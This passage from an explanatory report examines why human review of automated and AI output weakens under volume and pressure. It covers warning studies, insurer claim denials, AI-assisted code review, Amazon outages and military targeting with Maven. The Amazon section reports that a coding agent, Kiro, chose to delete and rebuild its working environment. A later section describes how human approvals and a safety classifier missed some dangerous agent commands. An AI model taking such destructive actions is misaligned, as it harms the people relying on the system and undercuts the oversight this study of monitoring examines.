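Of the 102 students in the analysis, 55 always saw the same notice design. They rejected 87 per cent of the risky apps at the start of the experiment but only 55 per cent at the end. The other 47 saw a notice whose appearance kept changing, and their rate fell less, from 87 to 76 per cent. Each additional notice reduced the estimated odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7 per cent with the fixed design and 1.2 per cent with the changing one.

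Some of the decline may have been reasonable, since the apps were safe and the students could have concluded from experience that the rules were too strict. But this applied equally to both groups, so it doesn't explain why the changing design worked better. In a separate five-day experiment using brain scans and eye tracking, Vance and colleagues found that people's attention to warnings fell with repetition but partly recovered overnight.

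Each student saw an average of about 71 notices in three weeks. A benefits worker who approves forty drafts each morning would see the disclaimer that many times before the end of the second morning. How quickly people habituate depends on how far apart the warnings are, so the worker's response might not fall by the same amount, but the worker also has less reason to keep reading. The app notices listed different permissions each time, so a student who read them could tell which apps to reject. The disclaimer is the same on every draft, so reading it wouldn't help the worker find the wrong ones, even if its colour changed.

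### Why doctors override most drug alerts

Many hospitals have software that interrupts doctors with an alert when they order a drug that might interact badly with another or cause an allergic reaction. Doctors override the alert if they go ahead with the order. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* cites earlier research in which doctors overrode up to 90 per cent of interaction alerts. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 interaction alerts for inpatients at a Saudi hospital in 2020 and found that doctors overrode 6,551 of them, or 92.2 per cent.

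In about 60 per cent of the overrides, the doctors said they would follow the alert's advice while still prescribing the drug. They said they would monitor the patient as recommended in 33 per cent of overrides, and adjust the dose as recommended in another 27 per cent. The override rate therefore doesn't mean that they ignored nine alerts out of ten. But some may have picked a reason just to close the window, and the recorded reasons alone cannot show whether the doctors did what they promised.

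Many alerts are also wrong about the patient. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses hospital records to find allergy alerts about drugs that the patient has already received. If the patient tolerated the drug before, a doctor is probably right to override the alert.

An override rate is therefore a poor measure of safety unless we know which alerts mattered. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 alerts concern a real danger and doctors override 920. The override rate is 92 per cent whether the 80 alerts they accepted include all 50 important ones or none of them.

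Doctors accepted far more of the alerts studied in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, 1,479 of 2,361 (63 per cent). The alerts concerned a group of common painkillers and appeared for patients whose genetic results showed that they broke these drugs down more slowly than usual. Doctors accepted 70 per cent of alerts for patients with the more serious form of the problem and 61 per cent for the others. The yearly rate was 60 per cent in both 2020 and 2024, so there was no sign that doctors were gradually coming to ignore the alerts.

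Doctors also overrode alerts more often when the patient had a record of taking these painkillers. They accepted 40 per cent of the alerts in those cases, while the published counts imply that they accepted about 96 per cent when there was no such record. They may have reasoned that a patient who had taken the drug before could take it again, although earlier use doesn't prove that it is safe. The two sets of alerts come from different hospitals and warn of different dangers, so the higher acceptance may not be due to the personal information alone.

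A disclaimer under every AI draft is like an alert that goes off for every prescription, and a reviewer who learns to ignore it is responding sensibly.

### Telling people about errors or about their responsibility

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) compared a warning about errors with a statement about responsibility. They asked 93 people, nearly all students, to imagine that they worked in human resources and to choose five out of ten applicants for a job. Each person did this twice, first for a head of marketing and then for the manager of a psychosocial facility, with up to ten minutes for each task.

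A computer dashboard rated the applicants, and the researchers planted three errors in the ratings for each job. The dashboard rated two applicants too high although they lacked an essential requirement, and one too low because it had supposedly failed to recognise the applicant's academic title. The opening page listed the ratings, but participants had to open the applicants' individual pages to find the errors.

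All participants read a basic description of the dashboard, and 28 received no other instructions. Another 33 also read that an AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. The remaining 32 read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions, and that participants were obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment and were responsible for the selection. They also expected to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

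| Average per person | Basic description | Warning about errors | Statement of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on interview transcripts, second task | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decision quality, out of five | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

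The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, people who had read it opened nearly seven more pages of detail than the basic group, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations. In the second, they opened more transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, spent more time on them and clicked more often in them, with differences of 0.55 to 0.64 standard deviations. The other fourteen of the eighteen measures of checking showed no significant difference.

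The statement of responsibility had no significant effect on any of the measures, although people who read it agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard out of a sense of responsibility (3.5 out of 5, against 2.6 in the basic group). In terms of the warning model, they had noticed, understood and accepted the message but did not measurably change what they did.

Neither message led to better choices. People who looked at more of the applicants' pages tended to choose better, with correlations of between 0.28 and 0.49, but this may be because careful people do both. The task was also easy. Every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. In the second task, the warning led people to spend more time on the chatbot transcripts, but the evidence of the planted errors was on other pages. The extra checking made them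 more confident but no more accurate, and they rated their own decisions 0.62 standard deviations higher than the basic group did.

The researchers also varied the detail on the opening page. Half of the participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, while the others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw the single percentage spent less time on that page, by 0.57 standard deviations in the first task and 0.44 in the second. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they checked elsewhere or in how well they chose.

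The experiment is too small to show that the statement of responsibility had no effect. In the first task, the results are compatible with an effect anywhere from four fewer detailed pages to eight more. A rough calculation from the published averages also suggests that the gap between the two messages, 15.2 pages against 10.5, could be due to chance. Overall, the results suggest that the warning about errors led to more checking, but they aren't good evidence that the statement of responsibility did.

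That is still discouraging for the clauses in AI contracts that make the customer solely responsible for evaluating output. Participants read the statement immediately before the task, learned the legal reason for it and expected questions about their decisions, whereas a front-line user may never see the contract clause. Skitka's group did reduce errors by making students answer for their accuracy, so responsibility can matter, but people may need to expect that somebody will examine their errors. The error warning also included an instruction to check all relevant information, which may have helped as much as learning that the system was fallible.

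### Disclaimers on chatbot answers

A disclaimer that makes people doubt everything can lead them to reject good advice as well as bad. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured both effects in an experiment with 400 online workers. Each person answered two difficult questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered on their own first, then again after reading advice from GPT-4o. The researchers selected the advice so that it was often wrong.

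One group of participants saw the plain advice. A second group saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it, because the chatbot might not know their full circumstances. A third group saw the words the model was least certain about highlighted in red. A fourth group saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

The table shows the results for the law school questions, for cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

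| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% |

The reminder gave the best balance. People who saw it followed wrong advice less often and right advice slightly more often, though the increase could easily be due to chance. Bo and colleagues use the ratio of these two rates to measure how well people tell good advice from bad. The reminder raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, a statistically significant improvement. Highlighting and leaving out the answer both reduced reliance on wrong advice by more, but people also seemed to follow right advice less often.

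With the jars, the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio. It reduced the advice's overall influence and made people less likely to adopt a bad estimate completely, but they may also have adopted fewer good ones. The share of correct answers to the law school questions did not differ significantly between the groups either. The experiment offers some evidence, from one of two tasks, that a general reminder can work.

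The study's conditions favoured the reminder. Participants saw it at most four times, so they had little chance to get used to it, and Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last in long-term use. Unlike the benefits worker, participants had also formed an answer before reading the advice. On the other hand, the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could verify the advice only by thinking again. An office worker with the documents at hand and enough time could do more with the same reminder.

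General warnings have been less successful in other tests. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on whether people notice false statements by AI systems, and concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial it describes, published in 2026, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Compared with no warning, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far the students followed its advice. In another experiment in the review, people who had read a message discrediting AI as a source trusted it less in general, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation still influenced them just as much.

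Todkar (2026) suggests in *The Transparency Trap* that disclaimers can even increase trust by making an AI seem honest about its limits. The evidence for this is slight, as it comes from written comments by some of the study's 52 participants. Participants rated short passages about finance, medicine and AI, with the disclaimer in different positions or absent, and the position made no significant difference. They rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was none, and between 3.23 and 3.40 when there was one, so these ratings are a poor guide to its real effect.

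Giving people something to check an answer against seems to work better than warning them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested several features of AI answers on 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources, or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Sources make an answer quicker to check, but an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to check.

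### The decline of medical disclaimers

Some disclaimers appear in the AI's answer instead of permanently on the screen, and in medicine these have become much rarer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so suggestions to see a doctor did not count.

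The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent in 2022 to 0.97 per cent in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2025 figure from four. Sharma and colleagues ran the tests between February and April 2025, so they do not cover the models people use now.

The paper reports that the share of answers about medical images with a disclaimer fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. But one of the four models from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, added a disclaimer to 69 per cent of its answers about chest X-rays and more than a quarter of those about mammograms and skin. A simple average of the four models would be about 10 per cent, so disclaimers for images did decline, but by less than the paper's headline figure suggests.

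If general disclaimers have little effect on behaviour, patients may not have lost much protection. The old disclaimers did contain some information, because they were more common for images that showed signs of serious disease. In 2023, GPT-4 Turbo included them in 52 per cent of answers about the most suspicious mammograms, compared with 34 per cent for mammograms overall. However, they were badly distributed across topics. In 2022 they appeared in 81 per cent of answers about mental health but only 0.3 per cent of those about drug safety and interactions, where an error can also be dangerous.

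The researchers accessed the models through a programming interface, which doesn't show the permanent warnings that companies display in their own apps. As disclaimers disappear from the answers themselves, those permanent warnings may be the only ones left, and they are the same whether the user asks about a rash or an overdose.

### Specific warnings and the time to use them

The most promising warnings identify a known weakness of the system and appear with the cases it affects. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments on three tasks in which people who had read where an AI tended to fail became better at detecting its errors and judging when to rely on it. They also review research in which people could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when the wording of an AI's answer matched the model's actual confidence. They caution that there is still little evidence of this kind.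 Skitka's group similarly found that explaining the two types of automation error reduced commission errors, while adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect. General reminders have at best a small and unreliable effect, and there is no good evidence that merely assigning responsibility increases checking.

A reviewer still needs time to act on a specific warning. In the earlier example, a reviewer with 120 cases a day had time to check 24 of them fully and missed about 2.7 of the day's 3.6 errors. Suppose the system flags 24 cases in which the income year looks doubtful, and these contain 60 per cent of the errors. If the reviewer uses the full checks on those cases, the number of missed errors falls to about 1.7. A general disclaimer would leave it at 2.7, because the reviewer already uses all the available time and still wouldn't know which cases to check.

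At 240 cases a day, reviewers have no time for full checks, so the flags would help only if they made the error visible at a glance, for example by showing the year in the draft next to the year on the payslip. The flags could also do harm at either volume. Reviewers might assume that a file without a flag was safe and make more omission errors, as the students in the flight simulator did when their aid gave no alert.

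To give such a warning, a deployer has to know where its system goes wrong, which means collecting errors from appeals, complaints and careful checks of a sample of cases. A vendor cannot easily do this for every customer, which is one reason vendors' disclaimers are so general. Wogalter and colleagues observed in 2002 that very few warnings in use had ever been tested.

None of these experiments varied warnings and time pressure together. Kupfer and colleagues gave everyone the same ten minutes, and the other researchers set no output target. The claim that pressure for speed makes disclaimers ineffective therefore combines two separate findings, that general warnings do little even when people have time and that people with less time check less. If general disclaimers have almost no effect, pressure cannot weaken them much further. Pressure could weaken a specific warning more, because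 a reviewer with enough time could have used it.

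## Human review of insurance claims and software code

Many employers combine output targets with warnings about AI. Journalists and researchers have documented some of the results at American health insurers and software companies, which ask people to approve large volumes of automated output. At two insurers, human reviewers did little more than sign off on claims. At a software company that doubled its output with AI, people also checked less, but the usual signs of faulty code did not increase.

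### Batches of denials at Cigna

Health insurers in the United States can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor at the insurer to review the patient's file first. Cigna, one of the largest insurers, handled some of these claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software compared the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that Cigna did not accept. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. ProPublica reported in March 2023, based on company documents and interviews with former officials, that the doctors could sign without opening a patient's file.

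In two months of 2022, Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims without reading them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, an article in the trade publication Becker's, quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying "We literally click and submit" and reports the doctor's account that fifty denials took ten seconds.

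Such an average leaves almost no time for careful reviews. If reading a file takes ten minutes, the doctors could have read at most one file in 500, even if they spent no time on the others. To read all 60,000 files in a month, Cigna would have needed more than sixty doctors instead of one.

Cigna says it uses the technology to verify the coding of claims, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. This may be a fair defence for some claims. If a policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor's review adds nothing to a comparison of the two codes. The patient's file matters when the patient had an unusual reason for the test, because the codes would not include that reason. It is not possible to tell from the published figures how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

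Cigna's procedure did not include opening the file, so a warning that PxDx might be wrong would have given the doctors nothing to do differently. Automation bias therefore does not quite describe this case. It better fits the benefits worker who approves a wrong draft despite having the payslip two clicks away and a few minutes to look at it.

### A forecast as a target at naviHealth

At UnitedHealth, another large insurer, staff were reportedly under pressure to agree with an algorithm rather than to work faster. In 2020 the company bought naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave hospital. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home or similar facility. Case managers enter details such as the patient's age, living situation and physical abilities, and the algorithm draws on records of six million earlier patients,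 according to a description quoted in the American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No*.

The medical news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays close to the forecast. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, STAT gave the target as within 3 per cent of the forecast in 2022 and within 1 per cent in 2023. Staff who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal.

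The companies repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was "merely a guide", according to a summary of the series by the Online Journalism Awards. A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the forecasts "are estimates only", that they help patients and facilities plan care, and that naviHealth does not use them to decide coverage. These statements resemble a disclaimer, since they imply that staff should use their own judgment. If STAT's account is right, the target pushed staff to follow the algorithm instead, under threat of dismissal.

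The margin was small. In one case that Ross and Herman investigated for STAT, the algorithm forecast a stay of 16.6 days, so 3 per cent is about twelve hours and 1 per cent about four. The 1 per cent target applied overall, so a case manager could balance a longer stay against shorter ones. But a manager with twenty such patients would have had only 3.3 extra days to share among them, and a single patient who needed five more days would have exceeded that unless others left earlier than forecast.

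The patient in that case was an elderly woman in Wisconsin whose insurer had hired naviHealth. A naviHealth medical director cited the forecast in arguing that she had recovered enough to leave, although medical notes described debilitating pain. Two days later, the insurer refused further payment. This happened in 2019, before the targets that STAT reported, so the forecast already had influence without them.

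A target for agreeing with the AI can damage human review more than an output target does. A reviewer with an output target can still check on a quiet day, and benefits if the check prevents trouble later. A case manager who must match the algorithm's forecast gains nothing from finding it wrong, however much time they have. Some systems make disagreeing take more effort than agreeing, and a target for agreement is an extreme form of this. Several naviHealth employees complained to STAT that the technology was taking over their medical judgment, even for patients who obviously still needed care. They had already noticed the errors, so a warning about accuracy would have told them nothing new.

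Such a target also makes evidence of the algorithm's accuracy unreliable. If staff make every stay match its forecast, the forecasts will look almost perfectly accurate even if patients left too soon. The original data had a similar weakness. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that some patients leave nursing homes because they cannot pay or have poor insurance, so an algorithm that learns from past stays learns these inequalities.

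### Why successful appeals do not give the error rate

In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth over the nH Predict algorithm. AI Incident Database's *NaviHealth* records the allegation that it had a 90 per cent error rate, a figure derived from how often appeals succeeded. Cigna's critics have a similar statistic for its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance for older and disabled people. A congressional committee noted in 2023 that members of these plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance. ProPublica reported that about 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded.

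These figures are compatible with a wide range of error rates. If patients appeal 200 of 1,000 denials and win 160, at least 16 per cent of the denials were wrong, but the figure could be as high as 96 per cent if the 800 unappealed denials were also wrong. The range is wider when appeals are rarer. According to federal data cited by PBS News Hour, insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of them. At that rate, even if 90 per cent of appeals succeeded, the error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

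People with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the success rate of appeals higher than the error rate across all denials. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 denials are wrong. If 40 of those 100 patients appeal and win, and 10 of the other 900 appeal and lose, then 80 per cent of appeals succeed although only 10 per cent of the denials were wrong. On the other hand, some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal. A successful appeal also does not always mean that the reviewer made a mistake, because the patient may have sent in a document that the reviewer never had.

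An insurer could estimate how many of its denials are wrong by having doctors reread a random sample. Rereading 300 files at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, half the time Cigna's doctors spent signing the 300,000 denials, and would give the error rate to within about six percentage points. But a wrong denial that nobody appeals saves the insurer money, so it has little financial reason to check. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth goes further and alleges that the company kept using a flawed model because so few patients appeal, Medical Xpress reported.

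In California, two Cigna members also sued, alleging that the company had not given insurance claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. In February 2025, a federal court in Minnesota dismissed several legal claims against UnitedHealth but let those for breach of contract proceed. The following month, a court in California let part of the Cigna case proceed. Neither court decided whether the allegations were true.

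Some states have changed their laws. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed professional, not an algorithm alone, to decide that treatment is medically unnecessary. Arizona passed a law, effective from mid-2026, that requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial made on those grounds. Arizona's rule targets batch signing more directly, but a duty to review cases individually does not limit how many a doctor may have in a day.

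### Twice as much code

The best evidence against the claim that pressure for output makes human review fail comes from software. Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague reviews before the company merges them into its shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

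The company reached the goal in ten months. Hardly any of the increase came when the goal was announced. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. At the April 2026 level of AI use, developers produced about one and a half times as much as before, relative to colleagues in the same months. The size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

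| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved twice as many without comment. By the end, nearly a third of pull requests had no human review. This supports the premise that output targets reduce checking, even though the target applied to the people who wrote code and affected reviewers only by giving them more to review.

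It does not support the further claim that less checking leads to more errors. Programmers can revert a change that causes trouble, restoring the earlier code, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues also looked at whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

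A revert, however, records only an error that somebody noticed, traced to a particular change and chose to undo. Reverts miss undiscovered security holes, code that works now but will be hard to change later, and mistakes that programmers correct with a further change. At the April 2026 level of AI use, each developer produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. Without the company's records of reported bugs, nobody can tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code. The check on repairs counted only fixes by the original author, so it would have missed repairs by colleagues.

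The company was also an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many newer projects, where AI helped most. The results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but not against a slow decline.

Even so, the contrast with the insurers is large, and the nature of the work explains much of it. Engineers can run automated tests on every software change, and the company also had AI reviewers, as well as bots that reported on test coverage, company policy and deployment. If a faulty change gets through, a page may break within minutes, and the engineers can restore the old version. A patient sent home too early cannot get those weeks back, and the case manager may never hear what happened. Mistakes also lose the software company customers, whereas wrong denials can save an insurer money. He and colleagues did not test which of these differences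 kept the revert rate down.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon also has tests, skilled engineers and fast feedback, and has still had trouble with AI-assisted changes, though how much is disputed. In December 2025, a cost-tracking service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, went down in one region. The outage lasted thirteen hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a Financial Times report that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on.

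Amazon blamed user error, specifically access controls that gave too much permission, and said the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. It received no customer inquiries about the interruption and denies that a second AWS outage reported by the Financial Times took place. But it added mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests it considered a second person's approval worth the delay.

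In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that left customers unable to check out or see prices for six hours. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an early version of an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference was deleted before staff met to discuss them. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, reportedly wrote that safeguards for such changes were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for the most important parts of the site. Fortune (2026) reported that he also planned to require more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes.

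Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems. Amazon's denial and this report could both be accurate, since a rule covering all changes to these systems would not be specific to AI.

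In the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. This was a commission error, although Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and says its systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Both descriptions can be true, because better safeguards would have limited the damage caused by the engineer's trust in the advice. There is no public evidence that the engineer was in a hurry. Amazon reportedly wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use its AI coding tool every week, but this was a goal for using the tool rather than a deadline.

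Amazon has since become more cautious about its measures. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that some employees had run AI agents on pointless tasks to climb an unofficial ranking of AI use. In new guidelines for engineers in October 2026, Amazon called counts of AI use "deeply flawed" as measures of productivity and warned against making them targets. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* adds that the criticism covers counts of code changes and code reviews. The software company in He's study had chosen merged code changes as its goal. Amazon also asks engineers to report when AI does not help their work, which gives them an official reason to bring bad news. Managers may still look at the usage figures, so engineers will have to judge how safe such reports are.

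### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents carry out tasks by running commands on a developer's computer, and many ask for permission before each command. A developer may see dozens or hundreds of these requests a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests.

Like the override rate for drug alerts, this figure means little unless we know which commands were dangerous. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests, a decline that resembles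 the habituation to app warnings.

An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Adding the testers' review would have raised the total only to 943, because they refused just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would probably have refused about 16 of the 116.

Anthropic was promoting the classifier as a replacement for permission requests, and the test favoured the classifier in some ways. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the study, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. But the drop from 17 to 5 per cent does not depend on the classifier.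 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, has also said that attention fades under repeated approvals, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*.

Users behave quite differently when the agent presents a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39 per cent of such plans. Some rejections must reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan. Still, developers know what they wanted, so they have an independent standard for judging the plan. They also make one decision about the whole task instead of many about its parts.

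### When human review can withstand higher volume

In the software company, the revert rate held up better under the higher volume than human review did. Automated checks can make thinner human review less dangerous. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 changes are faulty, that automated tests catch 80 per cent of the faults, and that human reviewers catch 30 per cent of the rest. Then 70 faults get through, and removing the reviewers raises the number to 100. If there are no tests, removing the reviewers raises it from 350 to 500. Human review therefore prevents five times as many faults when there are no tests. The insurers are roughly in that position, because no test can establish whether a patient still needs a nursing home.

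The calculation assumes that reviewers are as good at finding the faults that tests miss as they are at finding others. Those faults may be harder to find, as the testers' 6 out of 116 suggests. An employer that automates the routine checks therefore has to give its reviewers something the automated checks lack, such as knowledge of what the customer asked for or a conversation with the patient, and enough time to use it. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when the classifier is running.

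Feedback also matters because it corrects reviewers who have become too trusting and shows managers when a target is too high. Software teams often get it without asking, but an insurer would have to create it by rereading a sample of denials or finding out what happened to patients after they went home. Neither method would help a case manager who could lose their job for disagreeing with the forecast. Reviewers who are free to reject the output can make some use of extra time or better evidence, but STAT reported that naviHealth staff already had evidence that patients needed longer and had to send them home anyway.

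## Human review in military targeting

American commanders, like the doctors at Cigna, approve long lists prepared by other people and software. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American strike destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Several groups had reviewed the target. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry blame outdated intelligence, a shortened review and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not published its findings.

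### What Maven does and where people approve

The American military planned its strikes on Iran with the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one display, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons, according to the Air Force Times. Anthropic's model Claude, which runs inside the system, ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for striking them. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that Maven suggested targets for the campaign and supplied their coordinates.

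Identifying fixed sites such as naval bases depends less on AI. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. Analysts have built lists of fixed sites over decades. A base may therefore appear in Maven because someone classified it years ago, not because software recognised it in a recent image.

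Planners nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Reviewers normally look at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also describes "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a target that commanders can request.

Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. His assurance covers who decides, but not how long that person has or what evidence they see. A commander who reads the same outdated database entry that the software used has no independent evidence to check it against.

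### The Pentagon's argument for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memo seven weeks before the strike. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, told senior leaders that "speed wins" and that they must "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "imperfect alignment", but in AI research, alignment means making a system do what its designers and users intend.

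Hegseth's reason is that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. Commercial models are improving quickly, and he wants the armed forces to have each new model within 30 days of its public release. Delay can do harm that is harder to see than an accident. A soldier may die because a rival had better information sooner, and no inquiry would list slow procurement as the cause.

The memo concerns how fast the department adopts AI, not the pace of individual strikes. "Cycle time" refers to how quickly projects develop and deliver their tools. Hegseth likewise used "speed wins" about the department's AI office in a speech described in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. But one of the memo's seven leading projects is to develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence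 of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

The strategy could affect human review indirectly. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and a new board can waive requirements that are not set by law. Funding for AI tools will depend mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions. Judging tools by use can reward pointless use, as it did at Amazon. No public evidence shows that the memo influenced the review of the Minab target, and the military was using Maven before Hegseth wrote the memo.

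### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images examined by The Washington Post show a wall between the school and the base by 2015, separate entrances for the school by early 2016, and a play area by 2017. The school also had a website and posted on social media.

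The American target record did not reflect the changes at Minab. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the military's main target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the database. The Decoder, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says people reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

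The account of what happened next comes mainly from a Bloomberg investigation published in September 2026, which relied on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* describes the investigation in detail. Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. The school's old classification went into Maven, which helped combine the intelligence and set priorities. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target and remained highly confident throughout that it was a military site.

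The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams help commanders plan strikes and make sure that targets are really military (Michigan Public, 2026). The department had cut Central Command's team, which might have questioned the Minab target, from ten people to one. According to ProPublica, it refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign, but Bloomberg's sources said that nobody on the team looked at the Minab site before the strike.

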